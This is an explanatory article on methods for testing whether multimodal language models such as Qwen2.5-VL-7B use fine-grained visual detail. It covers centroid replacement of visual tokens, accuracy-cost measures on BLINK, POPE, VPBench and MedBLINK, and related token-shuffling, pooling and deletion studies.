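# Methods for testing whether multimodal models rely on fine-grained visual detail

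## How a multimodal model turns an image into an answer

Here, a multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. A separate component converts the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of a few thousand numbers each), called visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the words of the question. Researchers can alter these vectors before the model answers. For example, they can replace each vector with the nearest of a few hundred typical ones, which erases whatever distinguished it from similar vectors. In *The Cost of Language*, Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this partway through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Its average accuracy on six visual tasks fell by only 1.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 69 percent, which raises the question of whether the model ever used the erased detail.

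Researchers who remove fine visual detail may be wrong to conclude that a model doesn't rely on it. Whether they are wrong depends partly on where in the model the detail is when they remove it, so this section first explains how the model gets from pixels to an answer.

### One question, step by step

In this example, a model receives a street photograph, 448 pixels square, with a red bus in it. The question is "What colour is the bus?" and the options are (A) red, (B) blue, (C) green and (D) white. The sizes below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Other models differ more in these sizes than in overall design.

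The model cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, here 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 in total. A vision encoder, a neural network with 32 layers, turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers. In most layers, each patch exchanges information with its neighbours in a window of up to 8 by 8 patches, and in four layers it does so with every patch in the image. So the vector at the position of the bus's front wheel also contains information about the rest of the bus, and perhaps about the street. Deleting the vector for one region therefore also removes some information about other regions, and leaves some information about the deleted region in other vectors.

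The projector then joins each block of four neighbouring patch vectors end to end and passes the resulting 5,120 numbers through a small two-layer network. The network outputs a vector of 3,584 numbers, the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words. These output vectors are the visual tokens. This photograph yields 256 of them, each corresponding to a square of 28 by 28 pixels.

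The visual tokens then join the text tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own vector) in a single sequence: usually a little formatting text, then the image, the question, the options, and finally the position from which the model predicts its answer. The language model has 28 layers. At every layer each position holds a vector, its hidden state, and the layer updates that state by adding two things to it. In the notation of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*,

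$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $f_i^{\ell}$ comes from a small network that works on one position at a time. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. Attention builds $a_i^{\ell}$ as a weighted sum of vectors computed from other positions' hidden states, with weights (leaving out some bookkeeping)

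$$w_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & j \le i \\ -\infty & j > i \end{cases}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the layer computes from the two hidden states, $d$ is their length, and the softmax makes the weights nonnegative and sum to one. The causal mask $M$ has an entry of $-\infty$ for each position after $i$. This makes the weight zero, so position $i$ cannot draw on later positions.

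Because the image precedes the question, the visual tokens have the same values at every layer whatever the question is, so the model has to select the relevant detail at the text positions. Those positions can also copy information from the visual tokens. If the token "bus" has picked up the information "red" by layer 8, overwriting the visual tokens at layer 16 doesn't remove it. Both Zhang and colleagues and Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, blocked attention between chosen positions and found that text tokens do absorb at least general information from the image.

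After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a matrix to get a score for each of the roughly 150,000 entries in its vocabulary. A readout turns these scores into an answer. Paruchuri and colleagues use a fixed readout over four option letters, so the answer in the bus example is whichever of A, B, C and D scores highest. Other researchers let the model write out its answer and then parse the text.

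Some newer models feed visual information into the language model at more than one point. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder, passes each through its own projector, and adds the results to the hidden states of the first three language-model layers. Together with the vectors at the input, this makes four entry points. An experimenter who alters only the input vectors still lets visual information in through the other three, whereas an alteration at layer 16 comes after all four have merged.

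### Fine-grained detail

In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) built 128 pairs of images that differ only in the colour of one object. They made the pairs from 64 photographs by recolouring two objects in each, one at a time, from red to blue. For each pair, they asked one question about the recoloured object and a control question about the object they had left unchanged.

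Fine-grained visual detail is the information that distinguishes two pictures with the same objects, layout and general appearance but one small difference. For example, "a street with a bus in it" describes two photographs equally well if the bus is red in one and blue in the other. The detail doesn't have to occupy a small area. A bus can cover dozens of visual tokens, and its color might well survive a coarsening that would erase the direction of a thin stripe. The information an intervention removes may not be the information needed to answer the question, so an experimenter has to check both.

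A model relies on a visual detail if changing that detail changes the answer to match. If an edit turns the bus blue, the answer should change from A to B, and the answer to the control question should stay the same. A change from A to D would show only that the edit disrupted the model, which is a weaker finding.

### Present, used and needed

Discussions of these experiments often confuse three claims. The first is that the detail is present in the vectors, meaning that some procedure can recover it from them. The usual procedure is a representation probe, such as a simple classifier trained to tell red from blue using only the hidden states. The second is that the model uses the detail, meaning that its answer depends on it. The third is that the task requires the detail, meaning that nobody could do well on the questions without it.

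A detail can be present without being needed for the task, and the model may or may not use it in either case. If the question is about the weather in the street photograph, the colour of the bus is present but irrelevant to the answer. If the question is whether there is a bus at all, a model might respond to the lettering on the destination board even though the outline would have been enough, in which case it uses a detail the task doesn't need. If the question is about the lettering and the model guesses, it fails to use a detail the task does need, so removing that detail doesn't lower its accuracy.

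If a task can't be done above chance without some visual detail, a model that scores well above chance on it must have used that detail. If an intervention meant to remove the detail then barely lowers the score, it must have left the detail in place or come too late. On a task that doesn't need the detail, the same small drop is expected. The meaning of the drop therefore depends on whether the test questions require the detail, which is easy to overlook when the main result is a single number.

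### Accuracy cost

That number is the accuracy cost: baseline accuracy minus accuracy after the intervention, in percentage points.

$$\text{cost} = A_{\text{baseline}} - A_{\text{after}}$$

If a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly (70 percent), and 132 (66 percent) after researchers coarsen its visual tokens, the visual cost is 4 points. This is a net figure, so coarsening may have made 8 correct answers wrong and corrected none, or made 30 wrong and corrected 22. Those results would imply rather different things about how much the vectors matter. The visual cost is negative when coarsening corrects more answers than it spoils, as Paruchuri and colleagues report for the models InternVL2.5-8B (−0.9 points) and Idefics3-8B (−1.5 points).

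The drop in accuracy also misses any change that doesn't flip an answer. If the probability of "red" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still answers "red" and the drop is zero. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, therefore also tracked a margin, $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, on yes/no questions about objects. When they blacked out the object, the margin shrank, often without changing the answer. So a model can lose part of its evidence even when accuracy drops little.

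### BLINK and POPE

Most measurements in this debate come from existing benchmarks, two of which recur. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) recasts 14 classic computer-vision problems as 3,807 multiple-choice questions, some about a single image and some about several. The tasks include matching the same physical point across two views of a scene and reassembling a jigsaw. Humans average 95.7 percent and random choice gets 38.1. GPT-4V, the best model at the time, reached 51.3. Paruchuri and colleagues focus on the six tasks below; the model column gives the baseline accuracy they measured for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

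| Task | What the model must decide | Chance (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | Room above chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic detection | Which image is a real photograph and not a generated one | 25 | 47.7 | 22.7 |
| Visual similarity | Which of two images looks more like a reference image | 50 | 76.3 | 26.3 |
| Art style | Which of two paintings shares the style of a reference painting | 50 | 55.6 | 5.6 |
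| Counting | How many of some object the image shows | 25 | 66.7 | 41.7 |
| Relative depth | Which of two marked points is closer | 50 | 79.0 | 29.0 |
| Spatial relation | Whether a claim about where objects are is true | 50 | 88.8 | 38.8 |

The last column, found by subtraction, shows how many points the model can lose before it is just guessing. On art style that is under 6 points, so we can learn very little from a small drop there. The average over the six tasks is about 27 points, and a visual cost of 1.4 is also small compared with that.

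Fu and colleagues chose tasks for BLINK that are hard to put into words, and they tested the choice. They had GPT-4V write a detailed caption of each image, then gave a text-only version of GPT-4 the caption and the question. The text-only model beat GPT-4V with the actual images by 5.7 points on MMBench, a popular general benchmark, but did no better than chance on BLINK. This is decent evidence that a verbal summary isn't enough to answer BLINK questions, but it doesn't show that they need fine detail. A caption contains only what GPT-4V extracted from the image, and GPT-4V was poor at these tasks. Captions also lose some fairly coarse information, such as exactly where two markers sit, which coarsened visual tokens could well preserve.

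*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents POPE, a test designed to catch models that report objects that aren't in the image. Each item is a yes/no question of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", and half the questions are about objects that are there. A model that always answers "yes" therefore gets only 50 percent right. An early version of LLaVA answered "yes" 95 percent of the time and scored 54 percent. POPE chooses the absent objects in three ways. Random sampling picks any absent object, popular sampling picks the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset, and adversarial sampling picks those that most often appear with what the image does show, such as a mouse when there is a laptop but no mouse.

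Li and colleagues describe POPE's target as coarse-grained and exclude number, attributes and positions. Some questions can still require detail, such as when the object is small or half hidden, but it wouldn't be surprising for a model to answer most POPE questions from general appearance. Lan and colleagues, who used POPE as their main test, found that accuracy hardly changes when they delete a large share of the visual tokens at random. They point out at least three possible causes: the tokens may be redundant, coarse cues may be enough to answer the questions, or the model may infer the answer from regularities in language.

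### Three readings of a small cost

Researchers who see a small visual cost can read it in three ways.

- Coarse content suffices. The typical vector that replaces each visual token still conveys roughly what is where, the questions ask for little more, and the model's answers never depended on the rest.
- The detail is encoded but unused. The visual tokens carry information that would help with the question, and the language model fails to draw on it. Erasing the detail is then harmless for a bad reason, and a probe on the same vectors should outperform the model's own answers.
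- The detail is used where the test doesn't look. Text tokens may have copied it before the layer at which the researchers intervened, or the model may depend on it in other work, such as reading a scanned document, that the benchmark leaves out.

Which of these is true could vary by model and task. The same model could judge spatial relations from coarse layout, fail to use available traces of forgery in a generated image, and have the colour of the bus stored in its text tokens by layer 10.

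## Replacing visual tokens with cluster centroids

The 1.4-point figure comes from a procedure that Paruchuri and colleagues call centroid replacement. The typical vectors they substitute for visual tokens are centroids, each the average of a group of similar vectors that the model produced for ordinary photographs.

### The procedure

For the visual tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the steps are:

1. Run the model on 2,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, with a generic prompt. Record the hidden state of every visual token at layer 16. This gives 707,414 vectors, about 350 per photograph.
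2. Fit K-means with K = 256 to these vectors and store the 256 centroids. This is the centroid bank, and it stays fixed from here on.
3. Give the model a test question with its image and run it as far as layer 16.
4. For each visual token, find the nearest centroid in the bank.
5. Overwrite the token with that centroid.
6. Run the remaining layers and read off the answer in the usual way.
7. Do this for every question and compute the accuracy cost.

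The text version follows the same steps at layer 12, with its own bank. It overwrites every text token after the image, including the question, instructions and answer options. Neither bank uses BLINK labels or prompts.

K-means looks for the K centroids that lie as close as possible to the data. For vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it tries to minimise the sum of squared distances from each vector to its nearest centroid:

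$$\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{k} \, \lVert x_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

The usual algorithm starts from randomly chosen centroids, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. Different starts can produce different banks of centroids from the same photographs. Over five starts, the drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from replacing visual tokens ranged from 1.0 to 2.8 points. Each visual centroid represents about 2,760 of the recorded vectors on average.

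Some multimodal models replace vectors this way in normal operation. *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026) describes models that swap each patch vector for its nearest entry in a fixed codebook before passing it to the language model. Those language models are trained on codebook entries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was not trained on centroids, so part of any drop in its accuracy could come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing detail.

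### Full and partial replacement

An experimenter can also move a token only part of the way. If $x$ is the token's vector and $\mu$ its nearest centroid, the new vector is

$$x' = \mu + \alpha\,(x - \mu)$$

The difference $x - \mu$ is the residual, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it that the experimenter keeps. The token moves a distance of $(1-\alpha)\lVert x - \mu\rVert$.

In a two-dimensional example with a centroid at (2, 0) and a token at (3, 1), the residual is (1, 1), which has length 1.41. With α = 0.4, the new vector is (2, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 1) = (2.4, 0.4).

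| α | New vector | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 1.41 |
| 0.4 | (2.4, 0.4) | 0.85 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 0 |

Another token, at (1.5, −0.5), has the same nearest centroid. At α = 0 both tokens become (2, 0), and nothing later in the model can tell them apart. At α = 0.4 the new token moves to (1.8, −0.2), so the two are closer together but still distinct. Partial replacement weakens detail without erasing it. For any α above 0, the shifted token keeps the same nearest centroid, so anyone with the bank can recover the original, up to rounding, by computing $x = \mu + (x' - \mu)/\alpha$.

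Paruchuri and colleagues measure visual and text costs with full replacement. They use α = 0.4 mostly for a related technique, text centroid contrastive decoding. It runs the model once normally and once with partly replaced text, then pushes the answer scores away from those of the altered run:

$$\text{scores} = s_{\text{original}} + \alpha_{\text{cd}}\,(s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{replaced}})$$

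Contrastive decoding aims to raise accuracy by weakening the influence of the text. Several of the checks on the choice of centroids measure the gain from contrastive decoding, not the loss from replacing visual tokens, and a setting that doesn't affect one could still affect the other.

### What survives full replacement

After full replacement, each visual token is one of 256 possible vectors, so it can carry at most 8 bits (256 = 2⁸). One example from Paruchuri and colleagues has 1,314 visual tokens, which can together carry up to 10,512 bits. The 28 by 28 pixels behind a single token take 18,816 bits to store uncompressed, so replacement compresses the image very heavily. But the answer to a four-option question takes only 2 bits to specify, so the replaced tokens could easily still carry enough information to determine it.

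The 8 bits are a maximum that depends only on the number of centroids. *Taming the Entropy Cliff* (2026) notes that a token from its smallest codebook, which has two entries, can carry only 1 bit. The actual amount is lower when some centroids are much more common than others. If half of all tokens shared one centroid and the rest were spread evenly over the other 255, the average would be about 5 bits per token. Uneven use is a common problem with codebooks. *Selftok* (2025), which describes an image tokeniser with 2¹⁵ codebook entries, adds a term to the training objective to even out their use, but still reports that some entries fell out of use early in training. Ordinary K-means has no such term. Neighbouring tokens also tend to resemble each other (a patch of sky is usually next to more sky), which further lowers the total information they carry.

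Much of the information that survives replacement is about layout. Replacement changes the vector at each position but not the order of the positions, and the model locates each token in the image by its place in the sequence. If one centroid is typical of road surface and another of vehicle bodywork, the replaced tokens still form a rough map of the street with a vehicle in it. This map may hold more information than a grid of 256 kinds of patch, because by layer 16 each vector also contains information from other parts of the image. For example, a token's centroid could reflect "bodywork of a large vehicle" even though the token's own patch shows only flat red paint.

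A model that loses almost no accuracy under visual replacement may still have used the image. The April 2026 version of the paper overstated its result on a depth task from another benchmark, VPBench. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost no accuracy on the task under visual replacement, and Paruchuri and colleagues wrote that the visual channel contributed "effectively nothing" there. But the replacement tokens still held a coarse map of the scene, which may well be enough to judge which of two points is closer. To show that the image contributes nothing, an experimenter would also have to remove the map.

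### Residuals and visual detail

Full replacement erases within-cluster variation, the differences among vectors that share a nearest centroid. These may not match what a person would call fine detail, because k-means reduces squared distance and so preferentially separates vectors that are far apart in the model's vector space. Suppose that the vectors for road and bodywork are 10 units apart, and those for red and blue bodywork are 1 unit apart. Separating the first pair reduces squared distance by 100 times as much as separating the second, so with few centroids, red and blue will probably share one, and replacement will erase the colour. If colour were the larger difference, replacement would preserve it and erase something more important to a human viewer.

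Whether clusters line up with meaning has to be tested, and researchers start from different expectations. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) groups the hidden states of language models on the expectation that vectors with the same code share a meaning. *UniCode²* (2025) makes a similar assumption about image patches, although it uses 500,000 centroids and therefore far narrower groups. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that clusters of text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole documents) can reflect where a document came from instead of what it is about. The equivalent for images would be clusters that reflect lighting or camera quality. I expect any real centroid bank to contain both kinds of cluster, and a cluster's size doesn't indicate which kind it is.

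An experimenter can check whether replacement erases a particular detail. For colour, Du and colleagues' recoloured pairs would work. If the bus's tokens have the same nearest centroids in both versions, full replacement erases the colour difference at those positions. If many of them have different centroids, the colour has survived, and a low visual cost does not show whether the model needs it.

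### How the settings change what is removed

The number of centroids, K, determines how coarse the replacement is. With K = 1, every token becomes the same average vector, and with as many centroids as recorded vectors, replacement would leave the fitting photographs unchanged. Between these extremes, a larger K generally shortens the residuals, so replacement erases less, but the residuals can shrink slowly. As a rough rule, if the vectors spread evenly over d dimensions, the typical residual shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/d}$. For d = 20, going from 256 centroids to 2,048 shortens it by only about 10 percent.

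Paruchuri and colleagues varied K from 128 to 2,048 and the number of photographs from 1,000 to 50,000, and found nearly the same gain in all 30 combinations, with a mean of 5.2 points. That gain came from contrastive decoding with the best α chosen for each task. The April version also reported the gain with α fixed at 0, where K made some difference. The mean was −1.7 points with 64 centroids, +1.7 with 256 and −0.5 with 2,048. Choosing α afterwards can compensate for a badly chosen K. Neither experiment shows how K affects the performance lost when centroids replace visual tokens.

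The images used for fitting determine which visual differences get separate centroids. MS-COCO consists of everyday photographs, while BLINK's art-style task uses paintings and its forensic task includes generated images. A patch of brushwork is assigned to the nearest photographic centroid, and traces that distinguish a generated image from a real one probably end up in the residual, since the centroids were fitted without examples of them. Several BLINK tasks also show more than one image per question, so tokens from a later image can contain information from earlier ones. This can't happen when images are processed one at a time, as they presumably were during fitting.

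Paruchuri and colleagues compared banks from different sources. The MS-COCO bank gave a mean contrastive-decoding gain of 5.4 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.3 points for banks built from BLINK inputs. But the BLINK banks had 512 centroids and came from only the first 50 items of each task, and the decoding settings differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the source images.

The choice of prompt has very little effect on the visual bank but a large effect on the text bank. Because of the causal mask, a prompt placed after the photograph leaves the visual tokens unchanged, whereas the text bank consists entirely of states from the prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the text bank is built from 32,000 vectors, exactly 16 per photograph, which suggests that the same short prompt accompanied all 2,000 photographs. If so, text replacement overwrites "What colour is the bus?" with averages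 of states from the words of a different request. This would alter the text tokens much more severely than the visual tokens, and may explain why text replacement lowers this model's score by 27.2 points, almost all of its margin above chance. Comparing the drops from text and visual replacement would then reveal less about the relative importance of text and vision than the shared value of K suggests.

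A residual's contents also depend on the layer, because vectors keep absorbing information from elsewhere as they pass through the model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual replacement lowers the score by 21 points at layer 12 but by 2 at layer 16. Layer numbers also aren't directly comparable between models with different numbers of layers, since layer 16 is 57 percent of the way through a 28-layer model but only 44 percent of the way through a 36-layer one.

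### Changes between versions of the paper

Paruchuri and colleagues have revised the paper since April 2026. In both versions, replacing visual tokens lowers BLINK scores by an average of 6.5 points, and replacing text tokens lowers them by 25.9. In the revision, however, they describe several experiments differently and make weaker claims about them.

In April the researchers concluded that text representations overshadow vision in "a universal geometric imbalance". They now say that the gap measures relative dependence at two particular points in the model, because the two replacements happen at different layers and affect different numbers of tokens. They also note that the replaced text includes the question and the answer options, which the model needs however well it processes the image.

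Some of the corrections concern what the code does. The April version reported replacing the system prompt, the question and the options separately. According to the revised version, the code splits the text only by position. It treats everything before the image as the system prompt, the first 70 percent of the text after the image as the question, and the remaining 30 percent as the options. The code would therefore treat part of a long list of options as the question. The revised version also explains that a test of contrastive decoding at 16 layers used the layer-12 text bank at all of them. A layer-12 centroid isn't the average of any group of vectors at layer 20, for example, so the test provides little evidence about centroid replacement at other layers.

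The April version said that a set of 15 refits used 256 centroids. The revised version says that they used 512, with different software, and adds five refits with the main setup. It also says that answers were scored by comparing the scores of four fixed letters, whereas the April version described searching the generated text for an answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's baselines on the six main tasks are identical in both versions, so the new account of scoring is more likely a corrected description than a sign of new measurements.

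### Other ways to alter visual tokens

Researchers have several simpler ways to take information out of visual tokens, and a small accuracy drop means something different for each.

| Intervention | What it destroys | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Full centroid replacement | Differences among tokens with the same nearest centroid | Each position's centroid, and so much of the layout |
| Zeroing | The whole content of each altered vector | The number of tokens and their positions |
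| Averaging over a dataset | Everything specific to this image at the altered positions | A typical vector, and the number and positions of tokens |
| Deleting | The chosen tokens and their positions | The remaining tokens in full detail |
| Merging | Differences among the merged tokens, and their separate positions | An average taken from this image |
| Shuffling | The link between each vector and its position | Every vector in full detail |

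Zeroing, which sets a token's vector to all zeros, does not fully remove the token. In the attention softmax, a score of 0 still contributes $e^0 = 1$ before normalisation, so the position can still take attention away from others. Averaging over a dataset replaces the token with a mean vector computed from many images. Using one mean for all positions is centroid replacement with K = 1, and the contents of the visual tokens then carry 0 bits about the image. Comparing K = 1 with K = 256 would show how much the coarse map contributes to accuracy.

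Deleting tokens is a different test from replacing them with centroids. Paruchuri and colleagues regard the small drop in performance they found after centroid replacement as consistent with the success of methods such as FastV and VisionZip, which cut the number of visual tokens to save computation. Those methods work when different tokens carry the same information. If twenty tokens all encode a bus's exact shade of red, deleting ten does no harm because the other ten still encode it. Centroid replacement alters all twenty and can erase the shade from each. A model could therefore tolerate heavy deletion and still depend on fine detail.

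Merging falls somewhere between the two. Averaging the bus's twenty tokens into one loses the differences between its door and its windows, but the average comes from this particular bus, so it can preserve an unusual shade of red that a centroid from other photographs can't.

Shuffling visual tokens is nearly the reverse of replacing them with centroids, because it keeps the detail and scrambles the layout. Qi and colleagues (2025), cited by Paruchuri and colleagues, found that randomly reordering the tokens lowered performance by only 0.2 to 2.7 percent. Some layout information probably survived in the vectors, because the vision encoder had already mixed information across the image. A model that performs well under each treatment separately might still not perform well under both together, because it could use either detail or layout to make up for losing the other. Shuffling the tokens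 after replacing them would leave only the number of times each centroid occurs. For 1,314 tokens and 256 centroids, that is at most $\log_2 \binom{1569}{255}$, or about 1,000 bits, compared with 10,512 when the order is intact.

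## The case that models answer from coarse visual content

Full replacement at layer 16 overwrites all the visual tokens at once, so none of them keeps its residual. If the model still gives the same answers, the later layers didn't need the residuals to reach them. In symbols, let $c$ be the centroids nearest to the visual tokens, $r$ the residuals, $t$ the hidden states of the text tokens at layer 16, and $g$ everything the model does from there on. If

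$$g(c,\,t) = g(c + r,\,t)$$

for nearly every question in a test, then $c$ and $t$ are enough to answer that test. Because $t$ may include detail that the text tokens copied earlier, the conclusion applies only to the visual tokens at that layer.

Most flaws in the experiment would bias it against this argument. The unfamiliar vectors and the poor match between everyday photographs and BLINK's paintings should both lower accuracy. If accuracy still falls only slightly, the part of the drop caused by losing the residuals' information is probably even smaller. However, a model might do better on some questions without the residuals, and those gains could offset real losses on others.

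### Seven models on BLINK

Paruchuri and colleagues tested full replacement on seven open models from four families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the 771 questions in the six BLINK tasks described earlier. Averaged over tasks and models, scores dropped 6.5 points with visual replacement and 25.9 points with text replacement. The drop from text replacement was larger in 37 of the 42 combinations of model and task, equal in four, and smaller in one.

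| Model | Baseline (%) | Visual cost (points) | Text cost (points) | Visual cost as a share of accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76 | 16.2 | 34.7 | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73 | 16.1 | 31.5 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55 | 9.1 | 13.7 | 66% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 68 | 5.2 | 25.8 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69 | 1.4 | 27.2 | 5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 68 | −0.9 | 29.4 | none |
| Idefics3-8B | 59 | −1.5 | 18.9 | none |
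| Mean | 67 | 6.5 | 25.9 | 26% |

The last column follows from the others, given that random guessing averages 41.7 percent over the six tasks. Text replacement takes every model down to about that level or slightly below it. Five of the seven end at 41.8 percent, which is what we would see if they all chose the same letter every time. The text cost is therefore close to a model's whole margin above chance. When Paruchuri and colleagues report that text replacement costs four times as much as visual replacement, this amounts to saying that visual replacement removed about a quarter of the margin. (The text cost is a doubtful yardstick anyway, since the replaced text includes the question.)

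### A split between models

Hardly any of the models lose close to the mean of 6.5 points. The two Qwen3-VL models lose about 16 points each, roughly half of what they had above chance. The other five lose 2.7 on average, but their losses also vary widely. Qwen2.5-VL-3B loses 9.1 points, a large share of the roughly 14 it had above chance.

The case for coarse content is strongest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Idefics3-8B, whose accuracy changes by no more than 1.5 points after replacement. Paruchuri and colleagues take the two gains, of 0.9 and 1.5 points, as a sign that the removed variation can be mildly harmful. Chance is at least as good an explanation. If replacement changed whether the answer was right on one question in ten, the net change in accuracy over 771 questions would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so both gains are compatible with a small true drop.

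The models' initial accuracy may explain part of the split. On forensic detection, where chance is 25 percent, InternVL2.5-8B scores 27.3 and Idefics3-8B scores 30.3, so their scores have little room to fall. The Qwen3-VL models score 66.7 and 71.2. But even a fall to chance on this task would account for only 7 or 8 points of their average drop in accuracy across the six tasks, so at least half of that drop must come from the other tasks.

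Depth could also explain why replacement lowers scores so much in both Qwen3-VL models and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. These three models have 36 language-model layers, while the other four have 28 or 32. Layer 16 of a 36-layer model is about as far along as layer 12 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and replacement at that layer lowers Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 21 points. The three models might therefore show much smaller drops if replacement happened a few layers later. However, all three are Qwen models, so something else about the family could be responsible.

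The split also appears in a side experiment that tested ten models, including three from Google's Gemma 3 family, on RealWorldQA, a benchmark of everyday scenes. Under visual replacement, five models lost less than 2 points and the other five lost between 14.7 and 19.3. Only two of the ten are Qwen3-VL models, so large losses aren't limited to that series. Paruchuri and colleagues scored this experiment with a slightly different readout, so its losses are not directly comparable with those on BLINK.

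### Depth, correspondence and medical images

Paruchuri and colleagues repeated the measurement on two more benchmarks, VPBench and MedBLINK. They used 1,730 VPBench questions about which of two marked points is closer and 1,023 about which point on one object corresponds to a marked point on another. MedBLINK has 1,283 questions across eight tasks on medical images. They also tested two versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, on MedBLINK.

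| Model | VPBench visual | VPBench text | MedBLINK visual | MedBLINK text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.5 | 23.5 | 11.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 2.0 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.6 | 11.0 | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.2 | 2.8 | −0.7 | 1.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | | | 5.6 | 8.5 |
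| MedGemma-4B | | | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| Mean | 3.7 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 9.3 |

The average losses are smaller than on BLINK, but the same models lose the most and the least. The Qwen3-VL models lose an average of 9.2 points on VPBench and 11.2 on MedBLINK, while the other five models lose 1.5 and 2.6. Only LLaVA-OV-7B loses more from visual replacement than from text replacement, and only on MedBLINK.

Several of the small drops in score mean little, because the models were already close to guessing. Chance on the two VPBench tasks averages 37.5 percent. Idefics3-8B scores 40.6, so it couldn't have lost much more than 3 points even if it relied entirely on fine detail. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 42.2, and its drop of 4.5 points is nearly its whole margin above chance. The best evidence on VPBench that models rely on coarse content comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores 11 points above chance and loses only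 0.6.

Paruchuri and colleagues conclude that the visual variation within clusters is largely redundant at layer 16, which they call the decision layer (although about a dozen layers follow it in Qwen2.5-VL-7B). They also conclude that, under their protocol, the models depend more on fine structure in the text than in the visual tokens. They explicitly do not claim that the difference between the text and visual results is a causal effect of language. They also do not attribute the differences between models to training or architecture, which vary together in their sample. They note that the test doesn't show that any individual answer is grounded in the image.

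### Shuffling and pooling the tokens

Some support for the coarse reading comes from experiments that don't use centroids. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model that turns every image into 576 visual tokens. They shuffled the tokens just before they entered the language model. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on POPE and 0.3 on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial relations. It fell by 0.9 points on VQAv2 and 2.7 on GQA, which are both general question-answering benchmarks.

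Many of these questions may be answerable from an unordered collection of "some road, some bodywork, some sky". But this result can't show that residuals are unnecessary, because shuffling leaves them all intact.

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues averaged neighbouring image tokens to leave 256, 64, 16 or 1, and retrained the model for each token count. With a single token for the whole image, the largest drop across GQA, POPE and CV-Bench was 8.5 points. That token is a vector of a few thousand numbers, which can hold a lot of information but not a separate description of each patch.

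Retraining keeps unfamiliar vectors from hurting the model's performance, but the experiment then measures how little visual information the questions require rather than how much the original model uses. The original LLaVA, which was trained with 576 tokens per image, may use far more than a model retrained with one.

Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for their results: the model may rely mostly on what objects are present, or the benchmarks may not test spatial detail. To separate the two, they made 3,000 questions about simple coloured shapes for which the answer depends on position. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 71 to 80 percent right when the question was about a position in the image, such as the bottom, but only 34 to 39 percent when it was about the position of one shape relative to another. Shuffling can't lower accuracy much when a model already compares positions this poorly, so the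 small drops partly reflect that weakness. They are about as consistent with models failing to use available detail as with coarse content being enough.

### Tokens with nothing in them

Many visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B seem to contain no information about the image. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sorted the tokens into three classes as they enter the language model.

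- Sink tokens are almost the same vector in every image. Fan and colleagues identified some by their unusual length in the vision encoder's last layer, and others by very large values in two particular positions of the vector inside the language model. The second group attracts a lot of attention there.
- Dead tokens also hardly vary between images, but they attract little attention. To find them, Fan and colleagues grouped tokens that pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical directions). The largest group held about 30 percent of each image's tokens, and the vocabulary entries closest to it were mostly meaningless word fragments.
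- Alive tokens are the remaining 60 percent or so. They vary with the image and lie closer to the vectors for words.

They then deleted each class in turn and measured the average score over four groups of benchmarks. Two of the groups are also in the table.

| Tokens deleted | Average score | Locating objects | Reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 54.0 | 36.9 |
| All sink tokens | 52.8 | 54.1 | 37.2 |
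| All dead tokens | 53.7 | 57.7 | 37.1 |
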